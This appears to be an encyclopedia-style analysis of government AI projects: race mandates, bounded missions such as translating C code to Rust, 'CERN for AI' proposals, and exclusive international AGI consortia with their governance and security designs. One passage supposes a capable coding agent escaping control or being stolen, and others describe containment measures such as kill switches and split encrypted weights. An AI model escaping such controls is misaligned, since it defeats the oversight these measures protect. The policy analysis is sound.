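# State AI projects with bounded, scientific or defensive missions

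## What makes a state AI project's mission bounded

A state AI project is an artificial intelligence research or development project that one or more governments fund and direct. Its mission is bounded when it has a stated end or limit, so that outsiders can tell when the staff have fulfilled or exceeded it. Proposals for bounded projects include shared international laboratories like CERN, the European physics centre, and programmes that apply AI to particular scientific problems. Others would pay for public defences against threats such as cyberattacks, or would build only AI systems of restricted power. The usual alternative is a race mandate, under which the project must reach or keep the lead in AI, with no level of capability at which the task is done.

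The *2024 Report to Congress* of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), delivered in November 2024, contains a plain example of a race mandate. The first of its ten key recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program", a reference to the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). All 12 members of the commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security, approved the report.

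*The Great Refactor* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes using government money to translate 100 million lines of widely used open-source software from the programming languages C and C++ into Rust, a newer language, before 2030. Programs in C and C++ can read or overwrite memory they should not have access to, and attackers exploit these errors to crash systems or insert their own code. The Institute attributes around 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code to such errors. Rust's compiler, which turns written code into a program that can run, rejects most of them in advance. In 2030, an inspector with the list of libraries and a copy of the new code could establish how much of the job the team had finished. A similar inspection is hard to imagine for a goal such as leadership in AGI.

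AGI has no settled definition. The USCC described it as systems that are at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These are different standards, because a system could match a competent professional in every field and still be worse than the best specialist in each. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models, and it accounts for much of the cost of a large project. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many steps on its own, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser.

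### Four limits

A government can separately limit a project's goal, the capability it may build, the means and powers it may use, and its money and time.

The goal has a limit if some condition would mean the work is finished. A reasonable test is whether an outsider could recognise that condition without asking the project's leaders or looking at what a rival has done. The USCC's wording contains something like such a condition, since a country could acquire AGI and then stop, but the commissioners tied the money to "the goal of U.S. AGI leadership", and whether the United States leads depends on what China does next. The condition need not be a quantity. Under *TRACTOR*, a programme of the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, teams are developing tools to translate C into Rust automatically, and the translations must match the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer's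 work. Judges may disagree about whether a tool meets that standard, but they don't need to know anything about foreign programmes to decide.

A limit on capability restricts what the project may build. It might be a maximum amount of training compute, a ban on systems that act without human approval, or a rule that the models cover only one scientific field. Neither of the two proposals above sets such a limit. The USCC proposal aims for the highest capability, and the Institute for Progress proposal leaves open whether to set a limit.

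A mission can be bounded by its means and powers, which are what the staff may do to reach the goal. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, separated eight functions a public AI body might perform. Four concern research and its spread: safety research, building scientific consensus, developing frontier AI, and giving others access to it. The other four are setting standards, helping to implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as compute. A charter that permits safety research and forbids frontier development is bounded on means, even though the goal of making AI safer has no end point. The two American proposals differ greatly in the powers they involve. The USCC asked for broad multiyear contracting authority and a "DX" rating for items in the AI supply chain, which under US defence rules puts an order ahead of lower-rated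 and unrated ones. The translation project would have no power to compel anyone. Its staff would have to persuade the volunteers who maintain each library to accept the new version, though the Institute also wants federal purchasing rules to favour memory-safe software.

Money and time are the easiest limits to write down. The USCC specified neither a budget nor an end date. The Institute for Progress asked for about $100 million over three to five years, including $50–75 million from federal agencies, and proposed a time-limited nonprofit to run the project. It considered a team inside government but decided that independence would attract better staff. The project would therefore be state-funded but only loosely state-directed, through an advisory board that includes the security agencies. Legislatures also limit funding for projects that have no other limits. As the legal research group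 LawAI has pointed out, a US president cannot create new funding or legal authority by executive order, so an ambitious order still needs Congress to act.

A limit on a project's money can clash with a limit on its goal. The translation project's budget comes to one dollar per line of code. Wallach (2026), in a keynote at the NDSS security symposium, cited an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite one billion lines, or $1,000 per line. That is a single rough figure, and the Institute argues that AI has made translation cheap and that human reviewers' time is now the scarce resource. Still, the budget appears to assume a roughly thousandfold saving. If the saving turned out to be a hundredfold, the team would run out of money with nine tenths of the lines untouched, and its sponsors would have to choose between stopping short and extending the project, which would expand a bounded mission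 without anyone having intended it.

A project may be limited in some ways but not others. A three-year grant to "advance AI" is limited only in money and time. A permanent safety institute barred from training frontier models is limited only in its means. A translation project with a limited goal, a limited budget and few powers may still have no ceiling on capability. Which limit matters most depends on who is worried. A finance ministry will look first at the money, while a foreign government that fears what the project might produce has more reason to care about its capability and powers than its budget.

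### Bounded missions and limited systems

Projects with narrow missions often build or use general AI systems. A limited system is an AI system restricted in autonomy, generality or power, whatever the mission of the project that builds it. The translation project has a very narrow mission but would not use a limited system. The Institute for Progress wants the team to apply state-of-the-art models, including coding agents that fix faults on their own. It also advises against spending much on specialised translation machinery where current models struggle, because it thinks general models will probably improve enough to solve part of the problem by default. The project therefore relies on other developers continuing to improve general models.

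An agent that can read unfamiliar code, understand what it does and find memory errors in it has much of the skill an attacker needs. If such an agent escaped control or someone stole it, the modest wording of its mission would offer no protection. Protection would have to come from limits on its capability or means, such as running it on isolated machines and having people approve each change.

A mission can also be unbounded when its tools are narrow. Two governments could race each other with software that only designs chips or tracks submarines. Neither would have a point at which it could stop, because each would measure its success only against the other's performance. A government that wants to restrict both the mission and the system therefore has to write both restrictions into the charter, because restricting one does not restrict the other.

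### Four missions put to the test

"Rewrite this list of critical software in memory-safe code" passes the test on the goal, but it needs more careful drafting than one might expect, because a safe program may call on unsafe ones. An analysis of critical open-source projects published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre examined the dependencies of three projects written in memory-safe languages and found that all three relied on components in unsafe languages. A project could finish a list that omits those components and still leave the weakness in place, while a list that follows every dependency could grow very long. The Institute for Progress version also lacks a clear end because it measures success by adoption rates and the health of the surrounding software community as well as by finished translations, and nobody can say when a community is healthy enough. A version with a clear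 end would name the libraries, state which dependencies count, specify the tests that the new code must pass, and give a date.

A mission can have a numerical target and a deadline and still be unbounded. The US Department of Energy (2025) announced that the Genesis Mission, its AI-for-science programme, aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. But scientific productivity has no accepted unit. If officials count papers, AI can double the total quickly without anyone learning much, and if they count important discoveries, they will argue for years about which ones qualify. Doubling also wouldn't complete the mission, since every reason for wanting the first doubling is a reason for wanting another. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the executive order behind the programme, calls for a list of at least 20 scientific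 challenges. This looks more like a bounded goal, but the order also directs the energy secretary to update the list every year, so the programme has no end even if individual challenges are solved.

The goal "stay ahead of every attacker" depends entirely on opponents who adapt, even though it sounds purely protective. The Institute for Progress expects attackers to move to other methods as memory errors disappear, such as social engineering, which means tricking people instead of machines. It places protection against every possible route of attack outside its project's scope, which keeps the mission finite. Without that exclusion, a defensive project has the structure of a race mandate, with attackers in place of the rival country. It also tends to lose its capability limit, since the defenders can argue that they need models at least as strong as anything an attacker might obtain.

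"Build safe AGI for all humanity" is the most benevolent of the four missions and probably the least bounded. It resembles the mission of OpenAI, which the Rust Foundation, in a notice about the company's donation to the Rust language, describes as ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. Building the first working AGI would not complete the mission, because the developers would still have to keep the system safe through every later version and use, and distribute its benefits across the world. They would also have reason to fear that somebody else's AGI was less safe than theirs, which would give them a motive to build AGI first and stay ahead. The mission combines at least three functions that Ho and colleagues treat separately: developing frontier AI, doing safety research, and providing access. Their mapping of functions to objectives marks frontier development as a "maybe" for spreading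 beneficial technology, for safe development and for managing geopolitical risk, but marks setting safety standards as a "yes" for safe development. A government that wants to benefit humanity could decide on that basis not to build AGI at all.

### The case for a race mandate

The argument for racing depends on the idea of a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist the leader. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, warned of shifts in global power as China advances towards AGI, according to Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*. The US government has since declared on its official website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, that the country is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and intends to win. It argues that whoever builds the largest ecosystem will set global standards and collect the economic and security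 rewards. The same site lists the Genesis Mission among the government's efforts, so a programme with a list of scientific problems can be part of a national race.

The strongest case for racing to AGI instead is roughly that AGI would speed up weapons design, cyber operations, industry and AI research, so an early lead could compound. A limit that one government accepts doesn't restrain others, so on this view only states that someone else protects can safely bound their missions. If Washington bounds its projects and AGI matters less than people feared, it will have saved some money, but if AGI confers a decisive advantage and Beijing gets it first, the United States may never be able to catch up. Racing would also deliver most of the benefits that bounded projects promise, because the winning model could translate old code and search for new materials too.

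This is a serious argument, and its force depends on three premises that can be accepted or rejected separately. The first is that the lead would last, though rivals may be able to copy or steal the work within months. The second is that a state programme would reach AGI sooner than the private companies already trying. The third is that the race would not make AGI itself much more dangerous, though a programme that one side launches out of fear may lead the other to hurry and cut corners on safety. The USCC acknowledged that the United States already led in most of the ingredients of AI it examined, while China was advancing quickly. This does not refute the case for racing, since a leader may reasonably want to stay ahead, but it means that from the first day the mandate would have been to keep a lead, which is a goal with no end point.

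The commissioners have since considered more specific measures. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) devotes a chapter to China's effort to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to trained models. The AI proposals in Radio Free Asia's summary of the report, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), are fairly narrow. One is for independent security assessments of Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, before they go into designated uses such as critical infrastructure. Another would have exporters of advanced AI chips to China certify that the sales do not take manufacturing capacity that the United States needs.

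### Competitiveness and political viability

To be a real alternative, a bounded project must first be able to do its job while others race to build better models. Whether it can probably depends on the job. A team translating old code needs access to a good model but does not need to own the best one, and it benefits when commercial developers improve theirs. However, attackers get better models too, so the team faces a deadline it can't control. A public AI safety laboratory is in a weaker position. Ho and colleagues warned that one might struggle to get access to the models it needs to study, and that it might draw safety researchers away from companies where they would do more good. They also noted that staying at the cutting edge requires very large funding. It would be unfair to fault a bounded project for not matching frontier developers unless its task requires it to. If the task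 does, the project takes on the burdens of the race.

The second, political question is whether a government will adopt a bounded mission and keep to it despite changes of leadership, budget pressure and the temptation to add another goal. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that opponents of AI regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness, and they expected such pressure to grow as the technology developed. Opponents of any limit on a state project can make the same argument. Officials who want money for a modest scientific programme can also use it, which may explain some of the grand comparisons. McKenzie (2025) reported that members of the Trump administration likened the Genesis Mission in scale to both the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

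Public concern about AI does not settle whether a state AI project's mission will be bounded. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. It is unclear how the new majority will respond. Some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a proposed select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

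## What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

"CERN for AI" refers to several kinds of publicly funded, usually multinational AI institution that supporters model loosely on the European physics laboratory in Geneva. Some versions would have a bounded mission, while others would train frontier models with no defined endpoint. CERN's treaty sets some unusually clear limits, and a proposal that borrows its name may keep all, a few or none of them.

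### The limits in CERN's treaty

Twelve European states founded CERN to study particles at high energies, using accelerators too costly for any one of them. Its founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), came into force on 29 September 1954. Under Article II, the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The copy in the UK foreign ministry's treaty collection, FCDO (1960), shows that both rules were in the original text.

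These two rules limit CERN's means by governing what its staff may work on and what they must do with their findings. Article II also confines CERN to building and running laboratories for research on high-energy particles, including cosmic rays, and to organising cooperation through training, exchanges of scientists and theoretical work.

Only CERN's individual programmes are bounded. No discovery would complete the organisation's overall mission, since nobody can name the last question in fundamental physics. But the CERN Convention defines the basic programme by its machines: a proton synchrotron for energies above ten gigaelectronvolts and a smaller accelerator for 600 million electronvolts. An outsider could check whether the staff had built them and whether they reached those energies. Any later programme, and any change to a programme's definition, needs approval from two-thirds of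 all member states. The Convention also has rules for winding up a programme. A permanent institution can therefore carry out a series of bounded projects.

Each CERN member state chooses which programmes to join and pays only towards those, on a scale based on national income. The Council, where every state has one vote, can set a minimum period of participation and a ceiling on spending during that period.

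CERN's treaty sets almost no limit on capability. It describes machines by their energy, but the figure for the first large machine is a minimum, and the Council can approve a bigger one. The members later added a programme for a machine of about 300 gigaelectronvolts. Physicists had little need for an upper limit, since a more energetic collider doesn't endanger anyone. An AI charter copied from CERN's would therefore leave capability almost unrestricted.

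CERN's ban on military work is hard to remove because every member state must accept an amendment in writing. But the ban covers only CERN's own work, and a weapons laboratory can still read its papers. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) quotes a broader declaration from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, Russia, that others may use its results only for peaceful purposes. It is hard to see how an institute could enforce that after publication.

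### What the label covers

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) traces the first public use of the phrase to 2017, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a CERN for AI at the AI for Good summit in Geneva. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) still mentions only one advocate of the idea. Marcus wanted an institution that would share its results globally, bring many disciplines together and fund ambitious foundational research, which is fairly close to the original CERN. The phrase then spread. A June 2023 letter to the *Financial Times*, listed on the *CERN for AI* page of CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, dismissed talk of a CERN for AI as rhetoric. A few months later, Wright complained in *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping*, a project for an AI governance course, that some proposals were vague and that it was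 unclear whether they aimed at safety or at greater capabilities.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sorts the proposals into four versions by technical objective. The last column below shows which limits a charter for each version could include, though the label guarantees none of them.

| Version | What it would do | Limits a charter could include |
|---|---|---|
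| General facility | Supply computing resources to large AI research projects | Means: the staff run the machines and do not build models |
| "AI for Good" | Apply AI to problems such as clean energy and medical research | Goal: a fixed list of problems, each with a test for success |
| "AI Safety" | Improve people's understanding of AI systems and their ability to control them | Means: no frontier development |
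| "Frontier AI" | Train frontier models safely and for broadly shared benefit | Capability: a ceiling on what it may train, which would conflict with staying at the frontier |

Limiting what a general facility's staff may do does not restrict its users. If the operator lends enough compute to a team that wants to train a frontier model, the facility has supported frontier development, whatever its own charter forbids. The operator would have to restrict users as well, perhaps with a maximum allocation per project. The International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), launched by Switzerland, is the existing initiative closest to this version. Like CERN, it has an international membership, but it has no single large machine. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes it as a decentralised network in which partners pool compute, data and talent.

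The frontier version includes several ambitious plans. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, favours a single civilian effort that pools the resources of many countries and companies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Robinson, Segerie and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers". The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* takes up a call by the president of the European Commission and proposes a European project for trustworthy AI. These plans differ a good deal, but all of them need enormous resources, and a company could not safely ignore any of them.

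The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, made the widest survey of the label in 2026, cataloguing 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that had used it. The institute found four meanings: a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international safety institute that tests models, a way to make Europe competitive in compute, and a joint project to build frontier models. This account comes second-hand from a reply under *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post's author drafted the reply with the AI model Claude, so the institute may have worded its categories differently.

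Two of those four meanings are motives: to create a public counterweight to the companies, and to make Europe competitive with America and China. Whether a project achieves either depends on what those rivals do. A government could therefore found a "CERN for AI" with a goal structured like a race mandate, and the name would make this harder to notice.

The American policy research organisation RAND sorted the proposals differently. *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) reviews CERN's history, finds no consistent view of the form, function or purpose of a CERN for AI, and identifies five organisational concepts. It proposes to compare them with Porter's five forces, a tool companies use to judge how strong their position in a market would be. The forces are competition among existing firms, the threat of new ones, the availability of substitutes,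 and the bargaining power of suppliers and of customers. RAND aims to help policymakers assess which concepts might deliver the most value and what coordination problems each would have to overcome.

The tool gives a fairly bleak result for a joint safety laboratory. The laboratory's suppliers would include chip makers and the AI companies whose models it needed to study, and either could refuse to supply it or set conditions. Companies' own safety teams and national AI safety institutes would be partial substitutes. Its customers would be governments and developers, who might be free to ignore its findings. However, the tool assumes that an organisation has to capture some of the value it creates, which a public laboratory doesn't have to do. Safety research may be worth most to the public where no customer would pay for it, so a weak market position is not in itself a reason to withhold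 public money. Suppliers' power is a more serious problem, because without models to study the laboratory couldn't produce anything for the public.

### A joint safety laboratory

The safety version has the most clearly bounded mission of the institutions that would do AI research themselves. Ho and colleagues gave the most detailed description of it in 2023, calling it the "AI Safety Project". It would be a large scientific collaboration, like CERN or the fusion experiment ITER, to make advanced AI systems more reliable and harder to misuse. Its staff would study how to detect dangerous capabilities, train models to behave less riskily, and deploy them securely, with monitoring and accident response.

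The project would recruit engineers and leading researchers in AI, AI safety and other relevant fields, and give them a large supply of compute. It would get access to the most advanced models through agreements with the leading developers, so it would not have to train them itself. Ho and colleagues expected governments already concerned about the risks, such as those of the United States and Britain, to start the project with AI companies and civil society groups. Membership would widen later, so that developers elsewhere would recognise its research. Ho and colleagues also thought the project need not be purely intergovernmental, since much of the expertise is in companies and charities.

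Its publication rule would be less strict than CERN's. Staff would publish findings relevant to safety for anyone to use, but member states could jointly own other commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. This is a sensible incentive to join, though it would give members a reason to favour profitable research.

The main case for the project is that AI safety is a public good. Everyone benefits from a reliable method for controlling AI systems, including those who paid nothing for it, so each company and country has a reason to underinvest. An essay from around mid-2024 by Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, gives examples of what a joint laboratory could supply: tests of how robust models are, auditing tools, and datasets for finding harmful biases. These would also help to bound the mission, because a council could approve a three-year programme to produce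 a particular auditing tool and then check whether the tool worked. In *Prioritizing International AI Research*, Frazier compared subnational, national and international bodies for research on AI risks and concluded that an international one would be best.

Access to models is the hardest practical problem. Someone with close access could copy a model's weights (its trained parameters), imitate the model by collecting its outputs, or learn enough about its design to build another. Companies have a commercial reason to prevent this, and Ho and colleagues warned that it could also spread dangerous technology. They proposed restricting membership, dividing information among teams, controlling how researchers use the models, and reviewing the work internally. Each of these measures would make the laboratory less open than CERN, and outside scientists can't easily check a result if the model behind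 it is secret.

How much access the laboratory would need to companies' models depends on the research. Ho and colleagues pointed out that staff could develop tests for dangerous capabilities, and try to provoke harmful behaviour, through an interface that returns a model's answers without exposing its weights. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations take place inside a model, does require the weights, but researchers may not need the newest and most sensitive models. They could do some of this work on open-weight models, so the laboratory could begin useful research before every company agreed to cooperate. Without access to the newest models, however, it would be less able to warn governments about them, since older models may behave differently. Chatham House expected delays even if companies published their safety findings, because others would need time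 to learn of them and act.

If the companies refused all access, the laboratory's directors would have an argument for training their own frontier model, and they would already have the engineers and a large supply of compute. Training one would turn the safety version of the project into the frontier version. A charter could prevent this by forbidding training runs above a stated amount of compute, or by requiring a supermajority to approve them, as CERN does for new programmes. The compute limit is safer, because a council frustrated by the companies might well reach a supermajority.

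Hiring safety researchers away from AI companies has drawbacks. People close to a model's development may understand it better, and a company that loses them has fewer staff who can object to a dangerous decision. Ho and colleagues suggested joint appointments to reduce the loss. Chatham House shares the concern but adds that a public institution could attract people who do not want to work for large technology companies, and Ho and colleagues hoped that its prestige would draw in researchers from outside AI safety. The project would therefore add to the supply of safety research if it recruits mainly physicists, mathematicians and academics new to the subject, but it may do harm if it empties the companies' safety teams.

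*A CERN for AI is a distraction* makes a more basic objection. Its author thinks AI safety lacks enforcement and political will much more than research, so a research centre without powers would leave the companies' incentives unchanged. A new laboratory trying to catch up with the companies would also do little for safety, and would probably stay two or three model generations behind. The author would support an exclusive project that merged the leading companies and paused development elsewhere, but considers this unrealistic. The post instead recommends a treaty that forbids certain dangerous developments, followed by an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

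The author acknowledges that a reader who rejects the premises might reach a different conclusion. Inspectors need reliable tests for whatever the treaty forbids, and if those tests don't yet exist, the research to develop them is part of enforcement. The objection is stronger against governments that would treat a laboratory as a substitute for regulation. Chatham House, which is more sympathetic to the idea, also says the institution could not replace regulation and might be too expensive, too cumbersome or unnecessary.

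### Where the analogy fails

The comparison with CERN works best for equipment, since particle physics and AI both need machines that most universities cannot afford, but an AI project's technical lead would fade faster. According to Chatham House, more than 10,000 scientists and engineers contributed to CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, over about a decade. No rival could reproduce its collisions cheaply a few years later. In AI, Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls roughly tenfold every two years. A frontier project would therefore have to keep spending to stay at the frontier, while a safety laboratory that could work with slightly older models would see their cost fall.

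Chatham House notes that an AI facility could grow faster than a collider, because its operators can add chips and servers in modules. Negotiations between governments are harder to speed up. CERN's Convention entered into force nearly five years after the proposal for a multinational laboratory at a conference in Lausanne in December 1949.

Commercial competition is a larger difference. CERN faced little of it, because there was no immediate market for discoveries about subatomic particles, and physicists who wanted to use its accelerators had good reason to cooperate. The best AI models, however, belong to companies that earn money from them and pay their researchers accordingly. A public laboratory would need those companies' help while competing with them for staff, and this dependence would also give them influence over its agenda. An article in CERN Courier warns that new global institutions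 will have to deal with capture by multinational companies and with technological nationalism, neither of which troubled CERN's founders in the same way.

The two rules in Article II also fit AI badly. In particle physics, a ban on military work and a duty to publish usually support each other, because openness reassures outsiders that the work has no military purpose. An AI laboratory could follow both rules and still help an army, or a criminal, by publishing a method that makes models better at finding weaknesses in software. If it withheld the method, it would break with CERN's practice, and other countries might reasonably wonder what else it was hiding. AI is more dual-use than CERN's accelerators, so an AI charter, even for a laboratory devoted to safety, needs a procedure for deciding which results to publish rather than a duty to publish everything.

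The subject matter also differs from CERN's. Chatham House points out that the safety of an AI system depends on values and social effects as well as technical performance, and that some risks appear only when people put a system to a particular use. A central laboratory can test a model but cannot easily find out how an employer or a police force will use it two years later. This is a reason to keep the mission narrow and technical, and to leave the rest to regulators.

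Supporters of a CERN for AI reply that the original was also founded in a tense and distrustful world. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an article in Science|Business, argues that European nations pooled their resources under a binding treaty because none could match the United States or the Soviet Union alone. Seifert, who wants a CERN for AI in Europe, also points to American motives in an informal history of the founding. In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed a resolution to UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, supporting regional research laboratories. Seifert argues that American officials wanted to bring West Germany into European science and to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and that a large laboratory without test reactors served both purposes. He calls his account close to propaganda, a patchwork of inferences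 from about 20 hours of research, so his claims about American motives are best treated as a hypothesis.

The reply shows that geopolitical rivalry need not prevent a joint laboratory, and may even encourage one. But CERN's founders were mostly Western Europeans with some American supporters, and they did not have to share a laboratory with the Soviet Union. The precedent supports a laboratory shared by friendly states more than one shared by the United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are. Even CERN's looser ties with Russia proved fragile, and its council suspended the country's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

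If Seifert is right about the reactors, the founders also succeeded partly because they left out the most dangerous equipment. The Convention lets a member withhold any information whose release it considers contrary to its security, so joining did not oblige a state to give up its nuclear secrets. Governments that wanted to repeat this with AI would have to find a part of the field valuable enough to fund together and harmless enough to share. Some safety research probably qualifies, such as reliability tests and methods for detecting bias. A jointly owned frontier model would almost certainly be too dangerous to share, because it would give each government a capability that the others fear it having.

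## International projects meant to replace national ones

Some supporters of a shared frontier model accept that governments would fear one another's access to it, and try to reduce the danger by removing competition. An exclusive project is an international project that would be the only one allowed to develop AI above some level. Without competitors, its staff could in theory take as long as safety required. The main designs differ over who belongs, who decides, how the project protects its models and who benefits, and not all of them would outlaw competitors from the start.

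### One legal developer

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest design. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to train AI models above a set amount of compute. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Member governments would order cloud-computing companies, whose data centres most AI developers use, to block any larger training run elsewhere. Because cheaper chips would make the limit harder to enforce, members would also keep a directory of AI chips and refuse to export chips, designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

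Any state could join by treaty, and the United States and China might champion the project with an initial coalition. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted wide participation in the moratorium but would limit who took part in the most advanced research, choosing staff for their expertise, after security checks and with some regard to national balance. They left open how members would vote.

The laboratory would have no connection to the internet and would stand in a geopolitically neutral country, perhaps Singapore. Researchers would work in separate compartments and accept monitoring of their private lives. They could go to prison for disclosing secrets and would be barred from similar AI projects after leaving. The first benefits would be scientific results from narrow systems like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Sharing such results with one more country costs almost nothing. General-purpose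 systems would come later, if the consortium judged them safe enough, and members would then divide the profits equitably.

The staff would start at about the level of GPT-4, one of the largest models of 2023, and try to build an equally capable model whose safety they could prove. They would attempt more capable models only after that. If they could not prove a model safe, they would stop and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues conceded that they had little empirical evidence for these safer designs. They also conceded that more dangerous systems would beat such designs in open competition, which is a large part of why they want to ban that competition.

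### A lead built in stages

Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, would let a civilian project grow into a dominant position. Members would first design secure chips and data centres to keep thieves from taking whatever the project built. They would then pool their safety research and agree on a plan for building stronger models. They would combine their compute and technical secrets only after that, to push capabilities well beyond human level, and would finally distribute the results around the world. The steps would overlap, but he wants as much of the security and safety work as possible to come early.

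In his ideal version, the United States would lead from the beginning. He would bring in the rest of the Five Eyes (an intelligence-sharing alliance with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and countries important to the chip supply, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. He hopes that every country will eventually join, and thinks the members can't put off the question of China for long. Participants could commit gradually. One company might contribute 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then increase its contribution to 3%. Members could also make promises that bind them only once enough others have signed.

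Brundage would put AI capabilities in one project and spread out the power to make decisions about them. The most consequential decisions would need approval from a wider range of parties. Randomly chosen people might make some of these decisions, because a member with a secret AI project could use its vote to slow the joint one. Security would be tight, and each staff member might know only some of the technical secrets, but he doesn't want the project itself to be secret. Outsiders should know who can change a model's behaviour, and whistleblowers should be able to expose false claims by the leadership. The public would benefit through remote access to the strongest models, weaker copies in secure data centres and perhaps some open-weight releases.

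Competing with the project might be illegal, depending on how far the coalition had progressed. In the early years, its members would rely on a growing lead and use their intelligence services to monitor anyone outside the coalition.

### An inspectorate beside a single laboratory

The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a $15,000 grant for a proposal by Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, to create two institutions. An International AI Agency would monitor compute, and a "CERN for AI" would carry out frontier training runs in one facility. The main incentive to join would be access to chips, since only countries that made a verifiable commitment to certain safe practices could import enough to accumulate large amounts of compute. The facility would share its models with others under the agency's supervision.

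This separates the builder from the inspector. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals that also includes MAGIC, would have the consortium both study advanced AI and prevent others from developing it illegally, giving it an institutional interest in how strictly the world applied the ban. A weakness of Belfield's division is that member countries would keep large computing centres on their own soil, so a government that left the agreement would already have the chips for a national project. The agency might be able to give the other members some warning, but it could not recover the chips.

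### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note presented as work in progress, gives the most detailed rules for control. It models the project on Intelsat, the international consortium that developed the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) had argued that Intelsat is a better precedent than CERN or the Manhattan Project because people will probably use AGI more for commerce than for science or war.

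The founders would be the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries and large companies could buy shares. Taiwan, though central to chip manufacturing, would not be a founder, to make Chinese membership more likely. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the development. Members could train a model elsewhere with more than 10²⁷ operations only if the project approved the training and could verify that the model would not become able to automate much of AI research. This threshold is a thousand times higher than the one in the MAGIC proposal, which allows no exceptions.

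The United States would hold 52% of the shares, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. The eight other founders would share 15%, countries in good standing would hold 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, when to release its weights or what constraints to put on its values, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought expects that giving other countries a say over only a few questions would achieve most of the benefits of an international project and avoid much of the bureaucracy.

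The two-thirds rule may be weaker than it looks, because shares owned by companies carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, a two-thirds majority by itself. The requirement for the founders' consent would then be the only voting rule that could stop it, but Forethought's draft treaty text omits that requirement and mentions only two-thirds of the votes. Lawyers could easily fix this, but the smaller founders would have to insist on it.

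Physical controls would back up the votes. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that using them would require at least two-thirds of the founders. In return for not training frontier models or attacking members, countries outside the project would get cheap but restricted access to its models, some of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke these terms would lose all AI-related trade.

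### A limit on pace

None of these projects has a goal that an outsider could declare complete. MAGIC would begin with narrow scientific systems and move on to powerful general ones. Belfield's facility would continue frontier training in a single place. Brundage wants to go well beyond human intelligence, and Forethought says its project "eventually builds superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Under the Forethought treaty, members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. The interim agreement would end at that point, but the work could continue.

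The projects would instead limit how fast they advance, which is supposed to be bearable because they would have no competitors. MAGIC has the strictest limit, because its staff could not move to a more capable model until they had proved the current one safe. There is no agreed standard for such a proof for systems of this kind, so the rule's strictness in practice would depend on what counts as one. In the Forethought design, a two-thirds vote would settle the safety rules that govern each increase in capability.

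Forethought would also speed up AI development at first. It proposes training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that the project gets far enough ahead to slow down later. The plan would trade an earlier arrival of AGI for more control over when to stop. For its first few years, the project would have much in common with a race mandate, and foreign governments might not believe that it would later slow down.

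### Would a sole project be safer?

The case for an exclusive project depends on four assumptions: racing makes developers cut back on safety, a project without rivals can avoid this, governments are willing to join, and those that join can govern the project well enough to keep it from becoming a danger itself.

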